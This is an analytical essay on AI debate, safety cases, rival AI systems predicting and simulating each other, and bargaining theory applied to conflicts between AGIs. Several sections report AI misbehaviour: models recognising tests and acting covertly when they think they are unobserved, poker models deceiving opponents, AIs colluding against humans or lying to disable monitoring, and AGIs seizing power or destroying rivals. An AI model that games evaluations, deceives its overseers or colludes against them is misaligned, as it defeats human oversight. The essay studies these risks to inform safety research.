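A superintelligent debater may be far more persuasive than any person the judge has met. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader discussed a British policy question by text with a member of the public. The AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for about eight hours.

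The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers restricted a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. The effect had mostly faded five to ten months later, but this wouldn't help a judge who has to decide immediately.

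Nobody argued back in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. If a second AI argued the other side, the two AIs' persuasive effects might cancel out and leave the verdict to depend on the truth. The closest test is in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to influence how people read the rest. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong.

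Suppose an honest debater would normally win 60% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, an effect of this size would lower that to about 51% if only the liar used such tricks and raise it to about 68% if only the honest debater did. If both did and the effects simply added up, the honest debater would be back at 60%, but this last figure is a guess because no debate in the study had tricks on both sides.

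The study also provides less evidence about live opponents than its title suggests. The researchers left the other side's speeches as they were in the original debate, so that side never answered the rewritten arguments. A live opponent could point out the trick, which might reduce its effect, since the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers also kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

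Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in the same two, so the gap may be due to those two being easier rather than to an advantage in speaking first.

Other experiments show that equal skill isn't enough for persuasion to cancel out. Alice and Bob were the same model, yet Bob won nearly every contest until the researchers limited his words, because the judge favored length and his role suited that better than hers did. A judge's existing beliefs can also tilt a contest, since only one side has to overcome them. But Khan and colleagues found that a judge who could read genuine quotations was right more often when both debaters became more persuasive. Persuasion seems more likely to cancel out when both sides can say the same amount and the judge has reliable evidence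 to check.

### What would have to be proved

Before developers rely on a judge's verdicts to train a powerful system, they could be required to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one for a system trained through debate. The case starts with a claim about the system's safety and divides it into smaller claims, each of which needs support. Its writers must also address every reason they can find to doubt a claim.

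As Elasky and colleagues describe it, the argument needs debate to supply a trustworthy reward, along with assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. The experiments support some of these much better than others:

- The reward has to stay trustworthy while the debaters learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues achieved this for a while in mathematics, with a word limit. They haven't shown it for questions without a clear right answer.
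- Training has to converge on a strategy that the debaters can't easily improve. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other and found that both had roughly stopped improving by 40% of the way through. But a system can stop improving without having found the best strategy, and Alice never matched the accuracy she reached with the answer key.
- Training has to explore the behaviour that matters. If a system never tries a certain lie in training, no opponent exposes it and no penalty discourages it.
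- The honest debater has to be able to beat arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Prover-estimator debate offers a theoretical answer for some arguments, but none of these experiments tested it.

Even a system that met all four conditions would make mistakes. If it lied in one of every 1,000 changes to a company's software, 20,000 changes would contain about 20 lies. The company might survive 20 ordinary bugs, but a single lie that switched off the monitoring could ruin it. So the developers would also have to show that the system stays honest after training and that no single lie could do irreversible damage.

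Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how researchers have used safety cases for AI. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI alignment researchers have tended to write the justification once the system exists. For debate, the older practice would mean working out what harm a wrong verdict could cause before choosing the judge.

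## Predicting a rival by simulating it

A judge rules on what the systems have already said or done, but a party that could predict its rival could act earlier, for example by patching a weakness before the rival exploits it. It could base the prediction on the rival's past behaviour, on running a copy of the rival, or on reading the rival's code or internal states.

| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Where it falls short |
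|---|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | Logs of the rival's actions | Low | Situations the rival has never faced |
| Running a copy | The rival's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the inputs it will receive | A full run of the rival for every sample | Inputs the predictor can't foresee or reproduce |
| Code or internal states | Source code, weights and the activity inside the network | Trivial for a short program, possibly unlimited for a proof about a large one | Code or activity that nobody can interpret |

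Running a copy of a rival seems the surest way to predict it, because the two are the same system, but one run shows only one of the things the rival might do, since language models choose their words partly at random. If a rival misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a predictor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running a copy also requires the rival's weights, which developers guard closely, and a party that held them could search them for weaknesses to attack.

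*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) treats simulation as an extra move that one player can make, which reduces that player's payoff by c. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors, a thief picks a door at random, and being at the right door is worth 10 to the guard. Guessing is worth 5 on average. Simulating the thief and then going to the right door is worth 10 − c, so the guard should simulate if c is less than 5. This assumes that the simulation reveals the door the thief chooses. If the thief and the simulated thief each choose by tossing a separate coin, the simulation is no better than a guess, and the guard's average payoff is 5 − c.

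### When each simulates the other

Suppose system A decides what to do by running a copy of system B, and B decides by running a copy of A. The copy of B inside A has to run a copy of A, which has to run another copy of B. This continues without end, so no copy reaches a decision, and more computing power only lets the systems run more copies.

Researchers study this regress with the prisoner's dilemma. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a version in which each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Each player does better by taking, whatever the other does, but both get $1 if they both take and $3 if they both give. Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. Cooperation is stable if both submit the same program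 and it gives only to exact copies of itself, but an extra space in one player's code is enough to prevent it.

Oesterheld's own solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program with two rules:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program and copy what it does.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program. A draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.40 and therefore simulates B. The simulated B draws 0.71 and simulates A. This second A draws 0.03, which is below 0.05, so it cooperates outright. The simulated B copies it, and the real A copies the simulated B. Every run ends in cooperation this way, however many levels it takes. Each level has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last, so a run averages 20 levels, counting the original program as the first, and only about 5%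 of runs go beyond 60.

The program also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. An opponent that always takes receives its own $1 plus $3 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates without simulating it, for an average of $1.15. An opponent that always gives receives $3. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce the taker's average to $1.03, but the programs would then need 100 levels of simulation on average. That is little computation if each level runs a few lines of code, but if each level were a language model working on an hour-long task, one decision would take about 100 hours of computation.

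Filan finds the repetition wasteful. Oesterheld replies that software could recognise the pattern in the two programs, draw the number of levels at random and work out the result without running every level. This shortcut combines simulation with reading code, so it works only when the code is simple enough to read.

### Three or more parties

The program may never finish if there is a third party, because each copy must then simulate two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is 1.9 when ε is 0.05. At that rate, the tenth level has about 613 copies on average. The process would be certain to stop only if each program cooperated at least half the time without simulating the others, which would make it easy to exploit.

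Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first number below 0.05 is in fourth place, so each program acts as if it were in the fourth round of an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in the third round, it runs all the programs with the first number removed. Removing two numbers gives the second round, and removing three gives the first, in which every program acts without simulating the others. The number of rounds is capped in advance, so the simulations always end.

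Simulating a rival can still take a lot of computation. If three programs are in round 20 and each copy reruns all the earlier rounds, one decision takes 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, program runs. An operator who stores and reuses each result would need only 58 runs.

Without a common list of random numbers, the parties' simulations can disagree. Suppose two checkers can restrain a third system, Alice, only by acting together, and Alice misbehaves at random one time in ten. If each checker simulates Alice once with its own random numbers, both will see misbehavior only one time in 100. Their results also don't depend on whether the real Alice misbehaves this time. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without shared randomness can't sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing code. Competing companies would therefore need a source of random numbers that they all trust,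 as well as access to each other's systems.

The prisoner's dilemma also differs from the contests in a multi-party adversarial system because it rewards players for being predictable. If other programs can tell that a program will cooperate, they cooperate in return. Rivals that can predict each other in this way might also cooperate against the humans who rely on them. In a zero-sum game, a party gains by being hard to predict, like the thief at the two doors. The method for stopping the regress still works there, but copying the opponent is no longer a good strategy.

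### Proofs and oracles

A program can also avoid the regress by proving what its rival will do without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so the proof exists and both of them find it. The two programs don't have to be identical, or even written in the same language.

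FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would gain by defecting. A refined version, PrudentBot, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

The basic theory assumes that programs can search for proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. But Cooper and colleagues note that if the rival is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may still be difficult or impossible, whereas anyone with the weights can run the network.

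Rivals that meet repeatedly could learn about each other from experience. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will learn to predict a rival if it gave the rival's true strategy some chance at the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the rival reasons in the same way, because each agent's list of possible strategies must include the best response to beliefs about that same list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the list contains only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the opponent defects, the best response is always on the list. If tit-for-tat is added, the best response can be a strategy that isn't on the list.

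Leike and colleagues construct a list of every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best responses. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal chances, which makes the program equally likely to output 1 or 0. With this device, agents that use Thompson sampling eventually come close to an equilibrium, even in a game whose rules they don't know at first. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts on it.

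No computer can be a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but nobody can tell when its current answer is close enough to use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) adds that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned a known game played repeatedly. The 2025 paper supplies one, but it has the same limitation. The result shows that perfect mutual prediction isn't contradictory, but doesn't estimate how long real systems would take to learn it.

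### How small errors add up

Real predictors make mistakes. If a model of a rival is right on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting 200 steps in a row right.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting 200 steps right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

Errors do less damage when they cluster. If the 99% model always makes its mistakes in runs of ten, 200 steps contain only 20 chances to go wrong, and the model completes all 200 without a mistake 82% of the time.

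A single error matters most when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a monitor predicts that a rival intruder will try the mail server first, but the intruder tries the payroll system instead. The intruder now has different passwords and options than the monitor predicted, so the rest of the forecast no longer applies. A monitor that makes a new forecast after every move needs to be right about only one step at a time, but it loses the early warning that a longer forecast would provide.

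When people need only a total, errors in the individual predictions largely cancel unless most go in the same direction. If a rival handles 10,000 separate loan applications, a model that predicts each decision with 99% accuracy will get about 100 wrong. If it is as likely to mistake an approval for a refusal as the reverse, its forecast of the number of approvals will usually be within 20 of the true figure. If every mistake goes in the same direction, the forecast will be off by about 100.

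For safety, a predictor's overall accuracy is often less useful than its accuracy on disastrous actions. If a rival does something disastrous once in 10,000 actions, a predictor that always forecasts harmless behaviour is right 99.99% of the time and never gives a warning.

### How well language models predict other models

Measured accuracy is far below 99%. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested methods for forecasting how often language models would show particular behaviors. It scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

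| Method | Information used | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts itself | An abstract description | 0.04 |
| The model predicts itself | Its measured history | 0.19 |
| The model predicts itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicts it | Its measured history | 0.28 |
| Researchers run the model | Newly generated scenarios of a similar kind | 0.14 |

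Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the measurements, but even a model given the exact questions typically achieved less than a third of the correlation possible given the noise. Running the model on similar scenarios used the most resources and was one of the least informative methods, except for misaligned behaviour by models acting as agents, where the correlation reached 0.56. Although this is only one category, it is encouraging for rivals that want to run copies of each other, because it is the behaviour they would most want to foresee.

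The table also suggests that an outsider can predict a model at least as well as the model can predict itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each learned to predict the effect of changes to a prompt, once from data about itself and once from data about the other model. The models did as well when trained to predict each other as when trained to predict themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although a different pair showed some advantage from self-knowledge.

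*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured something different, so its findings only seem to contradict these results. It tested whose explanations of a model's behaviour most help a third model predict that behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those of outsiders, even stronger ones. A cooperative rival could therefore make itself easier to predict by explaining itself, but a checker is safer relying on the record because a rival with something to hide could give false explanations.

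Similarity may also help one model predict another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute in which some researchers found that models predict themselves better than other models can, while others replied that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, including themselves. If the second group is right, making the parties in a multi-party system as different as possible, so that they don't share blind spots, may also make them worse at predicting each other.

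Most of these studies concern a fixed model answering questions, whereas a rival adapts to its opponents. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models played long sessions of poker. Models with memory that lasted between hands learned to predict their opponents, and some reasoned about what their opponents thought of them. Models without that memory did neither in any repetition of the experiment. Only the models with memory used what they had learned about an opponent to deceive it, so a party can use the same logs to predict its rivals and to mislead them.

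*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests models at poker against opponents that learn by known rules, and scores a model's forecasts separately from its winnings. A model might win with good cards or a sound general strategy, without understanding its opponent. The paper points out that a model can also guess the next move correctly without following how the opponent's beliefs are changing. AI systems that check one another would need a test like this, because a rival that learns from each failed attempt could soon make their old forecasts useless.

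### When the copy knows it is a copy

A copy predicts its original accurately only if it behaves as the original would in a real interaction. The programs of Cooper and colleagues meet this condition by design, because a simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own and so can't detect that it is in a simulation. A language model may find clues that it is in one, such as an invented company name, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

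Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert behaviour became less common when the researchers raised the models' awareness of being tested, and more common when they lowered it. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

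Later that month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. This figure counts only suspicions that the model put into words, so it could have suspected a test more often. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

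Suppose a rival misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, a party testing copies of it will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. If a newer version recognises 98%, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, and the rival appears ten times safer even though its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

A party could make its simulations more convincing by replaying real tasks from the rival's logs. This works for ordinary situations, but a rival's first real opportunity to seize control of a power grid won't be in any log beforehand. The party would have to invent that scenario, and the rival may notice that it isn't real.

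### Could doubt keep an AI honest?

Some people hope to turn the problem into a safeguard, arguing that an AI will always behave well if it can never be sure that it isn't in a test. In *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mental Maths Mentor (2026) argues that any civilisation able to build a superintelligence would first run many simulations to test it, so a superintelligence should conclude that it is probably in one of them.

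| Situation | If the AI cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It passes the test and continues to exist | Its testers detect it and shut it down |
| Reality | It coexists with humans and has access to resources | It faces conflict and countermeasures |

Mental Maths Mentor concludes that cooperation is better in both situations. If that were true, doubt would add nothing, because an AI that knew it was in the real world would cooperate anyway. Doubt can change the decision only of an AI that expects to gain by defecting in reality. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation, L what it would lose by defecting there, and G what it would gain by defecting in reality. It cooperates if

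pL > (1 − p)G.

If G is 100 and L is 10, p has to be above 91% for the AI to cooperate. An AI that is 95% sure it is in a simulation therefore cooperates, but it may change its mind after looking for clues. Suppose it can recognise 80% of simulations and mistakes only 1% of real situations for simulations. When it finds no sign of a simulation, p falls from 95% to 79%, and defecting becomes the better choice. So the deterrent weakens as AIs get better at recognising tests, although Mental Maths Mentor predicts that it will strengthen as AIs become more intelligent.

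An AI's goals may also make L zero. An earlier LessWrong post, *Achieving AI alignment through deliberate uncertainty in multiagent systems*, proposed a stack of AIs that inspect and modify one another, with none of them knowing whether another supervisor sits above it. A commenter replied that an AI that wants to make as many real paperclips as possible can't make any in a simulation, so it should act as if its world is real. The commenter also argued that an AI could tell a video game from reality. A few simple equations describe the real universe, so an AI that expects the real world to be simple would find the game suspiciously complicated. The game would also need far less computing power than a simulation of reality. The author suggested that a supervisor could edit the AI's thoughts whenever it became suspicious. But a supervisor with that much control over another AI's thinking could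 probably correct its aims directly, without needing to frighten it.

The experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI provide some support for the idea, since their models behaved better when they suspected a test. They also show its weakness, because the models behaved worse when they were less suspicious. Mental Maths Mentor predicts that more capable AIs will defect less in experiments with several agents, but that result wouldn't settle the matter, because more capable models may simply recognise the experiments more often.

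In a more modest version, an AI only has to doubt a message rather than the reality of the world. Mental Maths Mentor points out that when one AI invites another to join a conspiracy, the invitation might be a trap. Developers could make this doubt reasonable by sending false invitations. If an AI gains 5 points by accepting a genuine invitation and loses 20 by accepting a false one, it has nothing to gain on average from accepting once at least one invitation in five is false. The AI must also be unable to tell false invitations from genuine ones, which is much easier to arrange for a short message than for a whole simulated world.

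## Simulating a conflict in place of fighting it

A party that can predict a rival's moves might also predict how a fight between them would end. Rivals could simulate the fight to learn who would win, and the weaker one could then yield without fighting, but both would have to believe roughly the same forecast. Drexler proposes a different use, in which AI systems play attackers and defenders in a sealed simulator while humans learn which defences to build. These players don't have to agree on anything, but the simulator has to contain the attacks that a real enemy would use.

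### Yielding to the predicted winner

In an online discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, one participant imagined a world with 100 AGIs owned by governments, companies and rich individuals. The AGIs would know nearly everything about each other and would "mostly avoid war because they know who would win", with the weaker one giving way in advance. The participant hoped that no AGI would hold more than 20% of the power, so that the others could stop any that became dangerous.

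Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, replied that he wished this were so but expected such a world to be "too unstable to last more than a few years". He thinks blowing things up is much easier than making things that resist being blown up, and that 100 AGIs would invent new weapons. Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked, and an AGI that disguised its attack could set two rivals against each other. Another participant expected the AGIs to merge, since war is wasteful and some deal is always better. Herd answered that a party can sometimes get more of what it wants by eliminating the others.

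Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out when such a deal exists. Suppose A and B dispute something they can divide, such as a supply of computing power, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fight harms A by an amount cA and B by an amount cB. If A wins with probability p, a fight is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. So A will accept any share above p − cA, and B will let A have any share below p + cB. Because fighting harms both of them, there is always a share between these limits that both prefer to war.

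In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it all, but fighting costs each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. A weaker party doesn't have to give up everything. If A has a 70% chance of winning and fighting costs each party 10% of the total, B can expect to keep between 20% and 40%.

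The calculation changes if the two have different forecasts. Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of A's chance. A now insists on at least pA − cA, and B will concede at most pB + cB. They can settle only if

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

Suppose A and B would each lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. They can settle if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by 15 percentage points, but not if they differ by 25. For example, if A thinks it has a 60% chance, it will insist on at least half the prize. If B puts A's chance at 45%, B will concede up to 55%, and they can agree on a figure in between. If B puts it at 35%, B will concede no more than 45%, and they fight.

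### How accurate the forecasts have to be

Two rivals with separate simulators will rarely get identical answers. Suppose each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If fighting would inflict a loss of 0.1 on each side, settlement fails when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 0.2, which happens in about 8% of disputes. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises this to about 24%.

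A hundred parties form 4,950 pairs. The table shows how many of them would be unable to settle if every pair had a dispute.

| Standard deviation of each estimate's error | Disputes without a settlement | Pairs unable to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 12 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 389 |
| 0.20 | 24% | 1,187 |

Most pairs of AGIs wouldn't be in dispute at any given time. But if a single war between them could devastate everyone else, avoiding most wars wouldn't be enough.

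Herd's worry about disguised attacks also fits this model. If A can attack without anyone finding out, it avoids retaliation, and its cost might fall from 0.1 to 0.02. The two sides can then settle only if their disagreement is no more than 0.12. With errors of 0.1, the share of disputes without a settlement rises from 8% to 20%.

Errors that both sides share do much less harm, because they cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 but a correlation of 0.8, settlement fails in about 6% of disputes instead of 24%. Similar AIs may therefore be better at avoiding war with each other, even though they may be worse at catching each other's mistakes. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AIs and humans, and similarly suggests designing AIs to analyse information as humans do, so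 that the two sides are more likely to agree about who would win.

Some prizes are hard to divide, such as control of a single off-switch. Fearon thinks payments or concessions on other matters can usually make up for this, and mentions Mafia bosses who shared out construction contracts by lottery. AI rivals could also hold a lottery, using a forecast of the conflict to set the odds. If both believe A would win a war 70% of the time, a lottery that gives A a 70% chance offers each side the same odds without the damage. The loser would still have to accept the result, which might be difficult if the winner could then switch it off.

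### Why rivals would hide what the forecast needs

Perfectly rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces their disagreements to information that only one side has. They could avoid a war by sharing it, but each also wants a good deal. A weak party gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may hide its strength because secrecy helps it win.

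Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 95%, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chance differed by 0.45. With combined costs of 0.2, they could have settled only if their estimates differed by no more than 0.2. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan had good reason to keep its plans secret.

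For AI systems, disclosure could be even more self-defeating. Suppose an AI knows of a software flaw that would let it shut down a rival's data centres. It could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it. A simulator that both sides trusted could read their secrets and report only each side's odds of winning. The two sides would have to agree on who should build it, and the simulator would have to test every weapon they submitted, since both would have a reason to submit fakes. Even the odds would reveal something, because a party that expected a 60% chance of winning and was told 30% would know that its rival was hiding something and could start looking for it.

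Asking a rival whether it would fight doesn't help. In Fearon's model, if A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would always sound determined, and A would learn nothing. An announcement becomes believable when it requires a sacrifice that a less determined party wouldn't make, as when a country mobilises its troops. But mobilisation can itself increase the risk of war.

War is possible even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A and B both think A has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and the damage from fighting would be as bad for A as losing 10% of the prize. A thinks the damage to B is equally likely to be as bad as losing 10% or 40%. B would concede up to 60% of the prize in the first case and up to 90% in the second. If A asks for 60%, it is sure of peace. If it asks for 90%, half the time it gets 90% and half the time it gets a war worth 40% to it.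 That averages 65%, so A does better by risking war. A flawless simulation of the battle wouldn't change this, because it wouldn't show A how much B minds the damage compared with how much it wants the prize.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect poor forecasts of a conflict when one side is an AI. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of victory. AIs can behave unexpectedly outside their test conditions, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He adds that bluffing may work better than usual against such an uncertain opponent. Most of these reasons would apply equally to a fight between two AIs.

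An accurate forecast can also lead to a settlement that gives the weaker side almost nothing. If A would win 99% of the time, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.5% of what is in dispute, it will demand at least 98.5%. Herd asks what happens if the deal that reflects everyone's power is one in which all but the first AGI are dead. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power because he thinks the model is of little use for a contest as unequal as one between people and ants. Rivals that agree on their current odds may still fight because one of them expects to become weaker.

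### Replacing the fight with something harmless

In a 2022 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for ways to make failed negotiations less destructive. They considered people who let software negotiate for them. By changing the software's instructions, these people can sometimes replace a harmful outcome with a less harmful one and leave nobody worse off, whatever the software would originally have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to work out beforehand who would win.

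*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies one way to replace a conflict with a simulated one. Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's property, and Alice threatens to burn down the company's warehouse unless the agent hands over some valuable data. The company puts up an empty shed that would be just as hard for Alice to burn, and designs the agent to care about the shed as much as about the warehouse. Alice can now threaten the shed with the same chance of getting the data. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, the company loses only the shed. If the warehouse is worth $1 million and the agent refuses 30% of the time, the company's average loss from fire falls from $300,000 to almost nothing.

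Unlike a policy of never giving in to threats, this doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has less reason to resist it. The company also doesn't need to know which of them is in the stronger position. But Alice has to believe the agent cares about the shed. If she suspects it would let the shed burn, she will threaten the warehouse. She also needs a small reason to threaten the shed, because the scheme as described leaves her indifferent between the two.

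*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another method, renegotiation, that uses a simulated conflict directly. The players' programs first compute the outcome without renegotiation. If it is wasteful, they replace it with one that is at least as good for everyone. Suppose two programs are dividing $100 and each demands $60. They would normally fight and end up with $30 each. If both include the same renegotiation rule, they can predict the fight and take $50 each instead.

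By definition, a safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been if the same programs had run without it. This doesn't stop a player who knows that fights will be called off from submitting a greedier program. Giving each side $31 instead of $50 would make greed less tempting, but would waste $38 of the $40 that the rule could have saved. Each side also needs to be sure that the other will honour the substitute, since the loser of a harmless contest may still be able to start a real one.

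### Wargames that show people what to defend

Drexler proposes simulated conflict for a different purpose. The wargames in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* would set superintelligent attackers against superintelligent defenders. Drexler hopes the results would help people reach a world in which defence is stable, so that safety doesn't depend on every AI being well behaved.

An attacking system might find a way to cut off a city's electricity, and the defenders might find that spare transformers would restore it within a day. People could then buy the transformers. They wouldn't need to know the probability of such an attack to within a few percentage points, and no enemy would have to accept the result. Drexler's proposal therefore avoids most of the difficulties in Fearon's model.

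The value of a simulated conflict depends on what the simulator contains. If it includes an attack that wouldn't work in reality, people waste money on a defence they don't need. If it leaves out a contractor carrying an infected laptop into a power station, the defenders never practise against that attack. The defenders may also learn tricks that work only in the simulator, such as exploiting a simulated enemy that never changes its plan. Human experts could catch some of these mistakes, but they would find it hardest to judge strategies that only a superintelligence could have invented.

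The wargames also conflict with Drexler's advice on preventing collusion. He recommends systems that make single decisions, see little of what the others do and know little about their general circumstances. He says collusion is easier when systems make repeated decisions and can observe each other's actions. A realistic wargame has many moves, and its players watch each other closely and need to know a great deal about the world. Designers could remove some of the opportunity to cooperate by starting every game with fresh copies of the systems that remember nothing of earlier games, but those copies couldn't learn from one game to the next.

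The results of a simulation could also be dangerous. A list of the best attacks a superintelligence can find would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it. Some defences also look like preparations for an attack. If one country disables a rival's missiles as a precaution, the rival is unlikely to see it as defence.

### Wargames played by language models

Nobody has run Drexler's wargames with superintelligent players, but researchers have had ordinary language models play imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each day, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences.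 All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

Those models are now several generations old. A single model also played every country in each game, so the study reveals little about rivalry between different systems. Rivera and colleagues warn that their instructions to the models probably affected the results, and that the games aren't strong evidence of how such systems would act in general.

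In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each action had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the scores. Payne could therefore measure both how aggressive the models were and how well they predicted each other.

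| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average forecast error, no deadline | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

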